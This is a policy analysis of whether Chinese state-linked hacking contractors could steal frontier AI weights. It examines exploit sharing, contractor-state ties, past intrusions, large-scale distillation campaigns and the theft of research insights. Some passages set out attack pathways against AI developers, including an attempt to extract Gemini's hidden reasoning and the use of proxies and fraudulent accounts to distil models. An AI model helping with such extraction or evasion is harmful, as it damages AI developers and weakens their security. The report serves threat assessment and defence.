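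Hackers can also get exploits, or the means to make them, without paying anyone. Some Chinese hackers used a flaw linked to the US National Security Agency's tools before those tools leaked in 2017. They had either found the flaw independently or caught the agency using it and copied the exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a 2025 campaign in which Chinese spies targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code that they could search for new flaws in the companies' products.

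### Waiting for an exploit to spread

i-Soon's connections did not give it everything it wanted. When its founders chose to wait for reliable versions of the Tianfu Cup exploits to "spread", they expected to receive only proofs of concept, which HarfangLab infers they lacked the resources to finish. A contractor can therefore know that a valuable flaw exists, know which police force has it, and still be unable to use it.

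i-Soon may have been unusually badly placed, though. Its founders mentioned how hard iPhone flaws are to exploit, and a proof of concept for a firewall might have been easier to finish. i-Soon also worked mainly for the police. A contractor with closer ties to the MSS, which runs the national database, might receive better material.

Waiting for the government to share an exploit may be a sensible strategy against soft targets. DeSombre Bernsen reports that small, elite "A-teams" seem to get new zero-days first. Once somebody discovers the attacks, the government shares the exploit with less skilled groups, down to the "D-teams". For example, several Chinese groups were using the 2021 Exchange flaws before Microsoft released its fixes. Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, cautions that this part of her study describes American views of China's system, because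 it did not come from Chinese experts. The i-Soon chats are first-hand, but they don't mention such tiers.

If the description is right, a D-team usually gets its exploits after defenders have begun to notice them. A company that takes months to install fixes is still vulnerable then, but a hardened developer that installs them quickly probably isn't, as long as a fix exists. This protection may be weakening. The Record quotes Google as saying that more Chinese groups now exploit flaws close to the date of public disclosure. Google thinks the groups may be developing exploits and passing them to one another faster than before.

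### How many zero-days do Chinese groups use?

Recorded Future attributes the use of 12 zero-days in 2023 to Chinese hackers, along with 5 in 2024 and 10 of the 104 it had identified worldwide by late 2025. It suggests that China may be saving its best exploits for a crisis, but concedes that the numbers may partly reflect limited visibility. They are also too small to show much of a trend, especially since China's count doubled after 2024.

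Google counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It attributed 42 of them. SecurityWeek reports that state espionage groups used 12 of these, and probably 3 more. China-linked groups were the most active among them, with at least 10 cases, according to VPN Central's *Google tracked 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, with enterprise targets rising fast*. The other 48 zero-days have no known user, so China's real total could be much higher.

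We can learn very little about contractors from these counts. Researchers attribute attacks to groups with labels such as UNC5221, which may cover a company, a state unit or several organisations that share tools. Even a correct attribution identifies only the group that used an exploit, and that group may have received it from someone else.

Private companies can produce excellent exploits. Commercial spyware vendors, which sell hacking tools to governments, were responsible for 15 of the 90 zero-days in Google's 2025 count and probably for 3 more, the first time they had led the count. Some chained three or more flaws to break into phones. A Chinese contractor with the right people could presumably do similar work, but the spyware vendors specialise in it far more than i-Soon did.

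### Would the state lend its best exploits to a firm that leaks?

China's security services seem fairly tolerant of contractors who get caught. DeSombre Bernsen argues that they care more about obtaining intelligence than staying hidden, because US indictments and sanctions have done very little harm to the managers of these operations. The services also have a record of helping outside hackers. US prosecutors alleged in 2021 that provincial MSS officers had supplied malware to Hainan Xiandun and evaluated software flaws for the company, though it was the MSS's own front.

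Losing an exploit before using it is a bigger problem than being caught after an attack. An exploit chain that works against a hardened target may have taken a year or more to build, and it loses most of its value once the manufacturer learns of it. i-Soon would have been a poor place to store one, because it could not keep its own files secret. HarfangLab's analyst suspects that a foreign hacking group took the files, but admits that this opinion has no factual basis. If the analyst is right, the group could also have taken any exploit stored on i-Soon's network.

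China researchers told DeSombre Bernsen that the government handles its most sensitive work in-house. Stealing a frontier model's weights would probably count as sensitive. The state would therefore be more willing to use its best exploits on such a valuable target, but less willing to give them to a contractor.

The state could avoid much of this risk by keeping the exploit on its own computers and bringing in the contractor's staff. HarfangLab found that i-Soon could send its experts to customers' premises to take part in operations. State officers could break in with their own exploit and let the contractor's staff do the slower work inside the target's network.

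## Could a contractor carry out a weight theft from start to finish?

A contractor probably could not steal a hardened developer's weights alone. Contractors have broken into companies, read their mail and stayed for months or years, but no public case shows one reaching data protected as carefully as a hardened developer's weights. A contractor could still do much of the work in a state-run theft.

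A contractor could plausibly take part in a weight theft in three ways. It could steal the weights alone, on its own initiative, and then sell them. It could supply access, malware or a relay network to state hackers who run the operation. Or its staff could do the hacking under intelligence officers, who choose the target and can call on the state's other resources. The table gives the closest public examples for each stage of a theft, most of which are allegations.

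| Stage | Working alone | Supplying parts | Working under state officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a foothold | Technology companies, law firms and others | QTFY trades access to victims' networks | Universities and Exchange mail servers |
| Gaining wider access | Ordinary company networks | Malware for several hacking groups | Little public detail |
| Reaching isolated machines | No known case | No known case | No known case |
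| Copying out a very large file | Terabytes from a phone company, with no known limit on outbound data | Relay networks that could carry the file | Mailboxes |
| Staying hidden for months | Almost ten years at a French university | Relay networks that disguise the traffic | About two months before Microsoft fixed the Exchange flaws |

### Stealing first and selling later

The best-known freelancers are Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, who were charged in March 2025. The Justice Department alleges that between August 2013 and December 2024 they and their partners broke into networks for profit, explored them, installed malware so they could return, and copied data to their own servers. Then they looked for buyers, only some of whom had links to the Chinese government or military. Their targets included American technology companies, defence contractors and law firms.

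Yin's alleged part in the Treasury breach is the most impressive item on this record. The hackers reached the sanctions office, the committee that reviews foreign investments, and then-Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen's computer, according to Nextgov's *US charges 12 Chinese nationals for hacks into government systems* (2025). Prosecutors date the intrusion to roughly September to December 2024, which is about the 100 days a thief would need to copy a terabyte under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day. But the hackers read unclassified documents on office workstations, which are more like an AI company's staff laptops than the machines that hold its weights.

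SentinelOne's *China’s Covert Capabilities* concludes that Yin probably worked alongside Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu, whom the MSS's Shanghai bureau allegedly directed. SentinelOne can't tell whether he was an employee, a subcontractor or another hacker taking orders from the bureau. If the bureau was involved in the Treasury breach, the case is much weaker evidence of what a freelancer can do without the state.

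Contractors may already have experience stealing as much data as a frontier model's weights contain. A spreadsheet in i-Soon's leaked files lists three terabytes of call logs from LG U Plus, a South Korean phone company. If the entry is accurate, that is more data than a one-trillion-parameter model takes up. But huge amounts of data leave a phone company's network every day, and nothing suggests that LG U Plus limited how much could leave the systems holding the logs.

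The business model is a bigger obstacle. The Justice Department says that much of what contractors steal in speculative attacks does not interest the Chinese government. A firm can survive that if each break-in is cheap and it can sell the contents of one mailbox while working on the next. Stealing weights would bring in no money for months, and a half-finished copy would be nearly useless, whereas half a mailbox is still worth reading.

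A contractor would have to pay for the whole operation in advance and accept that it might fail. At OC4, the operation could cost a firm like i-Soon about a year's revenue. Even if it succeeded, the firm would have little bargaining power, because few customers would have enough chips to make full use of the model and the Chinese state could simply demand the weights.

### Supplying parts to a state operation

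The evidence that contractors supply state hackers is much better. According to The Record, an FBI affidavit says that the MSS and the PLA were the main users of QTFY's scanning and relay platforms. CPO Magazine's *FBI and DOJ Seize PRC-Linked QTFY Hacking Platform* reports that the MSS paid the company behind them. It also describes another QTFY tool, Fast Labyrinth, an encrypted network that connects the hackers' servers to the organisations they have breached.

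QTFY's members also buy and sell exploits and access to victims' networks through freelance brokers, according to the FBI, NSA and CNMF. A state team might therefore be able to buy access to the network of an AI developer's supplier, but it would still have to get from there into the developer's own network.

Some of these firms also break into networks themselves. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* reports that, according to an October 2026 advisory, Integrity Tech procures and builds hacking tools, hosts infrastructure and breaches networks around the world. The Indian Express reported that CNN found QTFY's employer had recently advertised for engineers who could work on "large-scale penetration projects". The same company could therefore supply tools or infrastructure for one operation and staff for another.

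A supplier can provide malware for Linux, which i-Soon struggled to obtain. The security company Check Point found that three hacking groups with targets in 21 countries shared infrastructure and malware, including previously unknown programs for Windows and Linux. It traced the sharing to a common supplier that it calls CopperDragon, according to Cybernews' *Chinese spies are hacking the services you rely on*. Check Point describes CopperDragon only as an "entity", so it may be a company or part of the state.

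Shared tools are risky in a long operation. Check Point connected the three groups partly because they used the same malware, and a defender could use the same clues to find an intruder. If one victim of a supplier's malware discovers it and publishes its details, every other victim can search for it, including an AI developer whose weights are still being slowly stolen.

Shared exploits carry a similar risk. QTFY takes part in Chinese exercises in which teams attack the country's own infrastructure to test its defences, and it used the Ivanti zero-days against the American laboratories directly after one of these exercises. The US agencies do not say that QTFY learned of the flaws there, but if it did, other participants may have too. For a top-priority theft, the state would want tools that no one else was using. A contractor could build some of them to order, but the state would then lose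 much of the saving from buying a shared product.

Even with all these parts, the state team would still need its own way past the defences closest to the weights.

### Working under state officers

The case against Xu Zewei gives the most detail on how contractors take orders. Italy extradited him to the United States in April 2026, and he has appeared in court in Houston. According to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, he told an officer of the Shanghai bureau on 19 February 2020 that he had broken into a Texas university's network. Three days later the officer told him which researchers' mailboxes to open. Xu later confirmed that he had their contents.

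Prosecutors allege that the same relationship continued during the Exchange campaign. When Xu reported his successful intrusions in February 2021, an officer told him to get a list of other successful intrusions from a second officer. The bureau was apparently tracking access gained by several people and sharing it among them. A contractor in this position doesn't have to find every way in itself, and it doesn't have to guess what will sell because the customer has already chosen the target.

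The bureau may have supplied exploits too. According to SentinelOne, the Exchange attacks began in January 2021, the same month that a Taiwanese researcher announced he had found a powerful flaw, which turned out to be one the hackers were using. SentinelOne suggests that the bureau may have stolen his research, perhaps through an insider at Microsoft, and passed it to Xu and Zhang. It has no direct evidence for this, and prosecutors say the hackers were exploiting Exchange flaws from late 2020, before the announcement. The hackers may have stolen the research earlier or found the flaw themselves.

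These cases are less impressive in other respects. Xu's alleged victims included universities and a law firm, and the hackers mostly took mail. At the law firm, they searched the mail for terms such as "Chinese sources" and "MSS". The officers may have wanted only mail, so Xu and Zhang may have been capable of something harder. But even contractors who worked closely with the MSS are not publicly known to have broken into isolated systems.

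The contractors may also have too few people. Zhang's company, Shanghai Firetech, paid insurance for only 32 full-time employees. Its subsidiary in Chongqing, which SentinelOne thinks is probably larger, advertised for up to 25 student interns in 2018. The Shanghai bureau would probably have to combine several firms or add its own staff to reach the 100 people of an OC4 operation, as it may have done for the Exchange campaign.

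### What only the state is likely to bring

The state can supplement a contractor's work with people inside the target. In 2022 a US court sentenced Xu Yanjun, an MSS deputy division director, to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aircraft engine technology. The evidence against him is stronger than in the contractor cases because a jury heard it and convicted him on every count.

Xu Yanjun was targeting aviation companies by December 2013. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, he invited their employees to China, often to give a talk at a university, and paid their travel costs and a stipend. While MSS officers took the guests to dinner, Xu and his colleagues hacked or copied the computers in their hotel rooms. He also recruited insiders at a French engine maker's site in China and had one of them plant malware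 on the laptop of a visiting French employee.

Other officers from the same provincial department, in Jiangsu, allegedly directed hackers against the same industry from 2010 to 2015. They used insiders both to get in and to learn when they had been detected. In February 2014 law enforcement told the French company that it had malware on its systems, and the head of IT and security at its Suzhou office warned the hackers. They had an incriminating web domain deleted the same day, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*. A similar informant in an AI developer's security team would be extremely useful to a thief who needed to stay hidden for 100 days. No public evidence suggests that a Chinese contractor has run such an informant without state involvement.

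The Jiangsu officers also had help from Chinese industry. Prosecutors say that the MSS coordinated fully with the country's aviation organisations, while a state-owned company was working on a comparable engine. Engineers trying to build something know which documents they lack. In an AI theft, people who train models could similarly tell the hackers which files are needed to run the stolen weights. A contractor could hire such people, but the MSS could ask a leading laboratory for help.

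Some of this work took years to produce anything. The MSS registered Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, as an overseas agent in January 2014. Xu Yanjun gave him the names of at least nine potential recruits in the United States, and Ji obtained background reports on them. In 2016 he joined the US Army, planning to become a citizen and then get a top-secret clearance. A firm that charges by the mailbox has little reason to pay for a plan that takes years.

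State operations also fail. When Xu Yanjun tried to get engine secrets from an employee of GE Aviation, the FBI took over the employee's side of the correspondence. Xu received only a two-page document that the company had agreed to send. Belgian authorities arrested him in April 2018, when he arrived with cash for a meeting. State backing provides more methods, but it doesn't guarantee that any will work against a company that cooperates with investigators.

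State and private resources overlap. A contractor can bribe an employee, and RAND gives even OC3 attackers a good chance of success with two of the five human intelligence methods it assesses. Contractors may also make tools for physical operations. Shanghai Firetech has filed for patents on software for collecting files from Apple computers, controlling home networks and extracting evidence from smart appliances. SentinelOne thinks some of these tools could help officers who get close to a target's home, but nobody has publicly linked them to a real operation.

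A contractor wouldn't need ties to MSS headquarters to get this kind of help. A provincial department ran the engine thefts, and i-Soon already had customers at that level. If the Shanghai bureau has similar resources, its contractors might be able to use them once the bureau decided an AI developer was worth the effort.

### Could such a firm keep a secret?

i-Soon's staff complained about their pay, but their salaries were not all low. China Brief found that most technical employees in Chengdu earned between 10,000 and 16,000 yuan a month in October 2022, or about $1,390 to $2,220. A one-bedroom flat outside the city centre cost about 2,000 yuan to rent. The trouble is that any salary of this size is tiny beside the value of a frontier model. An employee with a copy of the weights could be tempted to sell it to a second buyer.

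State supervision did not prevent side deals in Jiangsu. Prosecutors allege that Zhang Zhang-Gui, one of the hackers working for the department, gave a friend versions of the malware the hackers had used against an American turbine maker. The friend then attacked a technology company in San Diego for more than a year and a half. The department's own hackers were trying to break into the same company, so the friend could have exposed them by using related malware carelessly.

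Contractors also leave a lot of evidence. QTFY put parts of its relay software in publicly accessible web directories. An email account with the group's name in it received a complaint about an attack on a healthcare organisation in 2020. Researchers, and then The Wall Street Journal, gained access to internal data from another firm, ZRON. Mint carries the Journal's article as *How a Chinese hacking firm tapped AI to supercharge cyber-spying*. ZRON's chats usually refer to customers by code names but sometimes name the police unit, according to Minval Politika's *WSJ*. Foreign governments whose documents appear in the files have not confirmed that the documents are genuine.

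Having customers also creates evidence, as Damon Rouse of Black Lotus Labs told CNN: "If you're getting paying customers, you have a paper trail." The Hacker News (2026) reports that he had been tracking QTFY's activity for more than 18 months. Investigators already watching a contractor's servers might see a theft in progress and warn the victim. A firm with many customers is therefore a risky partner for the most sensitive jobs, although the state's own security isn't always better. A researcher quoted in Mint found unprotected police servers of two Chinese surveillance platforms in 2025.

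Yet carelessness hasn't stopped these groups from operating for years. QTFY's email account received its first known complaint in November 2019, and the group was still scanning American targets in June 2026. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, DeSombre (2022) argued that China no longer cares enough about exposure to pay for stealth in all its operations. She also warned against judging an operation by its sophistication rather than by whether it achieves its goal.

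Her argument only partly applies to a weight theft. Once the thief has the file, it hardly matters if the FBI names the company, because the developer cannot get the copy back. To stop the theft, the developer has to notice it while the copying is still under way. Registering a domain in one's own name makes a hacker easier to identify, but not necessarily easier to detect during the intrusion. Messy work inside the victim's network makes detection easier, but there is much less public evidence about how carefully contractors behave there.

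The long stays are only modest evidence of such care. i-Soon appears to have been inside the systems of Sciences Po, a French university, for almost ten years. But Drew Thompson, the former US defence official who studied the leak, thinks that, except with soft targets like universities, i-Soon generally kept its access only as long as a system stayed vulnerable, and could lose it when the victim changed its passwords and updated its software. A hardened developer would do both regularly.

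### Low-level work or high-profile intrusions?

People who study Chinese hacking disagree about what the state leaves to contractors. According to China Brief, the MSS and the PLA use human sources to pursue strategically important intelligence, while much of i-Soon's work is low-level and aimed at soft targets, such as email and phone systems in Asia. The low-value contracts that SentinelOne found in i-Soon's files support this account. On this view, a contractor would be an odd choice for one of the most valuable thefts that China could attempt.

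Others think contractors do much more important work. In a report published by The Indian Express, experts told Reuters in August 2026 that private contractors routinely carry out high-profile intrusions for Chinese government agencies. One of them, Dakota Cary of SentinelOne, said the number of companies offering "niche offensive services" had exploded over the last decade.

China Brief's own evidence doesn't fully fit the first view. It says contractors excel at stealing technology, and it cites an analysis linking i-Soon to a 2022 attack on Comm100, a Canadian company that provides chat software to thousands of businesses. If the link is right, i-Soon went through a supplier to reach that supplier's customers, which is more ambitious than reading officials' email.

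SentinelOne's later study could reconcile the two views. It puts i-Soon among the "bottom feeders" and Chengdu 404, a larger and more stable business, a step above it. Firms like Xu's and Zhang's, which carry out specific orders from intelligence officers, are closest to the government. The division of labour then depends on the contractor. The MSS might give an important target to Shanghai Firetech but never to i-Soon. However, this ranking is based on a few firms, and it measures closeness to the state more directly than technical ability.

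"High-profile" also describes how important a victim is, not how well it is defended. In the August 2026 case, QTFY targeted famous organisations such as the Senate and NASA but failed to get into either. Some contractors probably do regularly attack important organisations for the state. But the experts did not say that a contractor could defeat layered defences without help, which a theft from start to finish would require.

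### The contractors nobody has caught

The best contractors may be missing from this record, since a careful firm with one customer and a few targets would be hard to notice. DeSombre told the commission that China's capabilities probably exceed what public sources show. She also said that an MSS contractor used the US National Security Agency's tools before they leaked. If the contractor rebuilt them from attacks it had watched, as she thought likely, it had far more skill than i-Soon displayed.

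The firms that prosecutors have named may have done much more than the public knows. Shanghai Firetech's patents cover tools for Apple devices, but nobody had reported its hacking group attacking such devices. SentinelOne suggests that the firm may have sold these tools to other MSS offices that researchers track under different names. The FBI may also have limited its charges to activity already linked to the group and kept the rest of its intelligence private. But the tools may never have been used in an attack.

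The lack of known thefts from isolated machines by contractors is only weak evidence that they could not manage one. Few organisations have defences like those in RAND's SL4 benchmark, so contractors have had few chances to fail against them in public. But the state's best operations are presumably hidden too, so allowing for unseen contractors does not by itself suggest that contractors are closer to the state's level.

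Even an excellent firm that nobody has discovered would face the obstacles to working alone. It would have to pay for months of work without a sale, and it would probably lack informants inside the target. It would also have easier ways to make money, such as selling exploits or taking well-paid government work. If contractors with the skill to threaten a hardened developer exist, the MSS has strong reasons to hire them and supply what they lack.

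## What have Chinese actors sought from AI developers so far?

As of November 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that hackers stole a frontier model's weights by breaking into a developer's network. In the known cases, Chinese actors instead targeted employees' computers and email, designs for the machines that train models, and the answers models give users. No public account of these cases names a hacking contractor.

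The lack of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring, since a developer might have missed one or not disclosed it. The best-known leaks of capable models are also weak evidence about hackers, because they seem to have started with people who had legitimate copies. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 after Meta shared it with outside researchers, and a Mistral model leaked in early 2024 through an employee of a Mistral customer.

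According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. Google is well placed to judge because it builds frontier models and investigates break-ins at other companies. But its statement covers only one year and only groups it already knew about. It may also leave out attacks on a developer's staff, since stealing an engineer's email is not a direct attack on a model.

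### Phishing, an insider and forwarded mail

In October 2024 OpenAI reported that hackers it suspected of being based in China had sent phishing emails to its employees. The hackers posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and attached malware called SugarGh0st, which would have given them control of the employee's computer. OpenAI said its security systems blocked the emails before they reached corporate inboxes. The security company Proofpoint had described what appears to be the same campaign in May 2024. It counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation, and thought the hackers might want unpublished information about generative AI.

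The phishing attempt has been only tentatively linked to China, and we don't know whether a contractor was involved. Phishing a few carefully chosen people is the kind of work i-Soon did, so a modest firm would have had the skills for it. The attempt failed at the first stage, against a defence that most large companies have.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, got much further without hacking anything. Prosecutors said that between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips, and the software and network equipment that make thousands of them work as one supercomputer. During the same period he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese technology company and setting up another of his own.

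In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that he intended or knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controls, but not that any official had recruited him. They presented him as building his own business, and no hacking contractor appears in the case.

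Ding's case has the strongest evidence of the three because a jury heard it. It also suggests why a state might prefer an insider to a contractor. A hacker would have had to find the right files and gain access to them, whereas Ding could do both as part of his job. But he took designs and know-how, not weights, so his success doesn't show that one employee could steal a frontier model.

The third case is an espionage campaign against universities, medical centres and military research institutions in the United States and Canada. Google attributes it to a China-linked group that it calls UNC6508 and dates it from September 2023 to November 2025. According to Reuters' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S., Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*, the hackers first exploited flaws in servers running REDCap, a web application that many research bodies use for surveys and databases.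 They stole REDCap passwords with custom malware and used them to get into the victims' networks. They then automatically forwarded any email containing one of nearly 150 keywords and search terms to a Gmail account they controlled.

The extent of the group's interest in AI is hard to judge. Infosecurity Magazine says the campaign specifically targeted proprietary AI research, but Reuters lists AI as one of several subjects, along with military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, unmanned vehicles, cyber warfare programmes and medical research. That range of subjects looks more like a general order for scientific and military intelligence than a plan to catch up in AI.

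Google's analyst linked UNC6508 to China based partly on its methods, which are broadly consistent with earlier Chinese hacking, and on the information it sought. Neither is evidence of who employs the group, so it could be a contractor, a state unit or a mixture of the two. Its mail forwarding resembles i-Soon's Outlook product, which kept copying a victim's new mail, but many hackers steal mail this way. None of the known victims was a frontier AI developer.

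### How Google's assessment changed

In a report dated 8 September 2026, Google found that spies and criminals had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of the year. It described company AI assets, "from model weights to cloud compute quotas", as high-value targets, according to CNN.

The thefts that Google described in detail did not involve frontier developers. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* gives two examples. In one, hackers stole a healthcare organisation's own AI models, AI research data and drug research. In the other, hackers stole source code, prompts and scripts for running models from a company that generates media with AI. In both cases the hackers used the stolen material for extortion, which points to criminals more than to a Chinese intelligence service.

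A company like this may have trained a small model for one purpose and stored it with its other files. The model could still be valuable enough to hold for ransom, but the thief might not face isolated machines or a limit on outbound data. Such thefts show that hackers now consider models worth stealing, but not that anyone can steal a frontier model from a company that has built its defences around it.

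The September findings are compatible with Google's February statement because that statement concerned state groups attacking frontier models in 2025, while the findings cover many kinds of attackers and victims in the spring of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the targeting "went beyond AI labs and frontier AI companies", which implies that some of those companies were targets, but it gives no example of a successful theft from one.

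By November, much of Google's concern was about stolen access to AI. Criminals were breaking into companies' cloud accounts and running AI models at the victims' expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and up to $1 million in the worst cases. Underground shops resold the access. Google found prices of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens on Russian- and Chinese-language markets, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*.

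Google's November report named a Chinese contractor, which it calls LEAKY CASTLE, but NTN24 mentions the firm among hackers who use AI models for reconnaissance and for analysing stolen data, not among those who steal models. Other China-linked hackers misused an AI provider's file storage to move data out of a victim's network, but IT-Administrator does not report that they broke into the provider itself.

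### Copying a model through its answers

The largest known Chinese effort to obtain American AI capabilities has relied on distillation, which doesn't require breaking into the developer. In distillation, a company sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely distill their own models, and Google sells a service for it. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model against its terms of use. Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that rivals no longer have to hack a developer to copy some of a model's abilities if they can use the model through its API, the interface through which customers' software sends it questions.

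Answers are most useful for training a student model when they include step-by-step reasoning, because the student can learn the method as well as the result. Developers usually show users only a summary of that reasoning. Somebody used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Google's Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attempt as it happened and protected the reasoning.

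Later attempts were far larger. ITmedia reported that by September Google had seen one with over 100 million prompts. The attackers used proxies and spread their prompts across thousands of stolen logins and fake accounts. In February Google had attributed distillation attempts to companies and researchers around the world, so the practice is not limited to Chinese actors.

In February 2026, Anthropic alleged more specifically that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A typical account might therefore not look suspicious, so a developer would have to notice that many accounts were working together.

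The US government made broader allegations in September. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The table gives some details.

| Company | Period | Some of the models it queried | What it allegedly sought |
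|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, writing, tasks that a model carries out as an agent |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Software engineering, mathematics, data for later stages of training |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Opus and Sonnet | Software engineering, customer service, image and character creation |
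| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, Gemini 3 Pro | Step-by-step reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 | Coding and agent tasks |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data, among others |

The agencies say the companies got around bans on Chinese users through "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that pass on requests and hide who sent them. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. If a provider blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another. This setup resembles the relay networks that hacking contractors sell, but the agencies attribute the campaigns to the AI companies themselves. They think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but do not say it ordered them.

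The agencies' lists are a poor guide to which American model contributed to which Chinese one, because some of the details don't fit together. The agencies say that DeepSeek used the models on its list to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and two of the listed models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out that August and September. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These problems don't undermine the basic allegation, which Anthropic had made separately.

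Beijing rejects the accusation. CNN quotes the Chinese embassy in Washington as calling the American complaints a "deliberate attack" on the progress of China's AI industry. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China's AI development reflected its own scientific strength and self-reliance. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose covert distillation amounts to theft.

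The agencies and Beijing disagree most about how much distillation matters. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the companies' AI development and say it saves them considerable time and money. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of obtaining the distilled data. But distilled answers make up a tiny share of a large model's training data. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of that.

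A small amount of good data can still have a large effect late in training. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples from its own models to make several smaller open models much better at reasoning. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would be 20 times as many, though probably of mixed quality. It seems likely that distillation saved the Chinese companies a lot of work, but they still had to build capable models of their own to train on the answers.

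### Would anyone still want the weights?

A distilled model learns to imitate another model's answers, and it learns best the subjects its makers asked about. If they sent mostly programming questions, it may improve greatly at programming and very little at chemistry. Its makers also don't get the original model's training methods, and a distilled model with less capacity than the original may be unable to match it, however many answers it is trained on.

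A company can distil only a model it can query. A developer may keep its most capable model for internal use, or offer the public a version that refuses certain requests. A company that distils the public version collects those refusals instead of the dangerous answers, but it could train the refusals away if it had the weights.

Developers can also interfere with distillation while it is happening. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly changing the answers sent to suspicious accounts so that they are less useful for training. The agencies say Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect these changes. A thief with stolen weights would avoid altered answers by querying a private copy, which they could do indefinitely, and could distil it into a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

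Distillation probably reduces the commercial demand for stolen weights because it is so cheap. At the black-market prices that Google found, ten billion tokens would cost between $1,000 and $250,000. An operation in RAND's OC4 category could cost up to $10 million and might produce nothing. A Chinese AI company can also sell a distilled model openly, whereas a stolen model might contain a watermark that identifies its owner.

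China's large AI companies are among the few potential customers able to use stolen weights. If they can get much of what they want by querying the models, contractors have even less reason to attempt the theft on their own initiative.

The intelligence services and the military might still want an unreleased model, or one without safeguards against helping with hacking or weapons research, and distillation supplies neither. Their demand for stolen models could also grow if American developers learned to block distillation, since theft would then be one of the few remaining ways to copy a leading model. So distillation makes contractors less likely to steal a model in the hope of selling it, but does much less to discourage theft that the state orders.

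### Why know-how is easier to steal

Algorithmic insights are a more realistic target than weights for most contractors, because employees have to share them in everyday email, documents and conversations. At 100 megabits a second, 10 gigabytes of email and documents would take about 13 minutes to copy, compared with 22 hours for a terabyte of weights.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI messaging forum in early 2023 and taken details of the company's AI designs from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government, so even one person without state backing may be able to steal some of a leading developer's know-how.

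Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved about every eight months the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a developer two years behind would need eight times as much computing power to match the leader's results. Stealing the right techniques could remove much of that disadvantage, which would especially help a Chinese company that cannot buy enough advanced chips. But the eightfold figure combines many separate improvements, some already published, and a thief is unlikely to get them all.

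The study identifies 44 ways in which insights can leak, compared with the 38 attack methods in RAND's earlier work on weights. More importantly, participants in the newer study rated human intelligence threats, and other risks that arise from a developer's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level from OC1 to OC5. For weights, RAND had found no method that gave an OC1 attacker even a 60 percent chance of success. An amateur who can't copy a terabyte from an isolated machine might still hear something useful from a researcher who talks too freely at a conference.

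Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also define five security levels for insights, parallel to those for weights. The third adds formal rules for classifying information, a programme to detect disloyal insiders, divisions within the network and checks on suppliers. The fourth and fifth could require government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A developer also needs suitable protection for its weights, partly because someone with the weights can work out some of the techniques used to make them.

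A developer can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. RAND gives the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 but its insights only at level 2. Such a company would be trying to keep its weights from a standard state operation, but it might lose its insights to an OC3 group. i-Soon could perhaps have assembled such a group from its best people. Few developers would find it easy to protect their insights as well as their weights, because researchers work faster when they can share ideas freely.

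Mailbox theft is also a service that contractors already sell. i-Soon allegedly charged $10,000 to $75,000 per mailbox, so at those prices ten researchers' mail would cost $100,000 to $750,000. i-Soon's platform sorted mail after the theft, but UNC6508 did some of the sorting inside the victim's network by forwarding only messages that matched its keywords.

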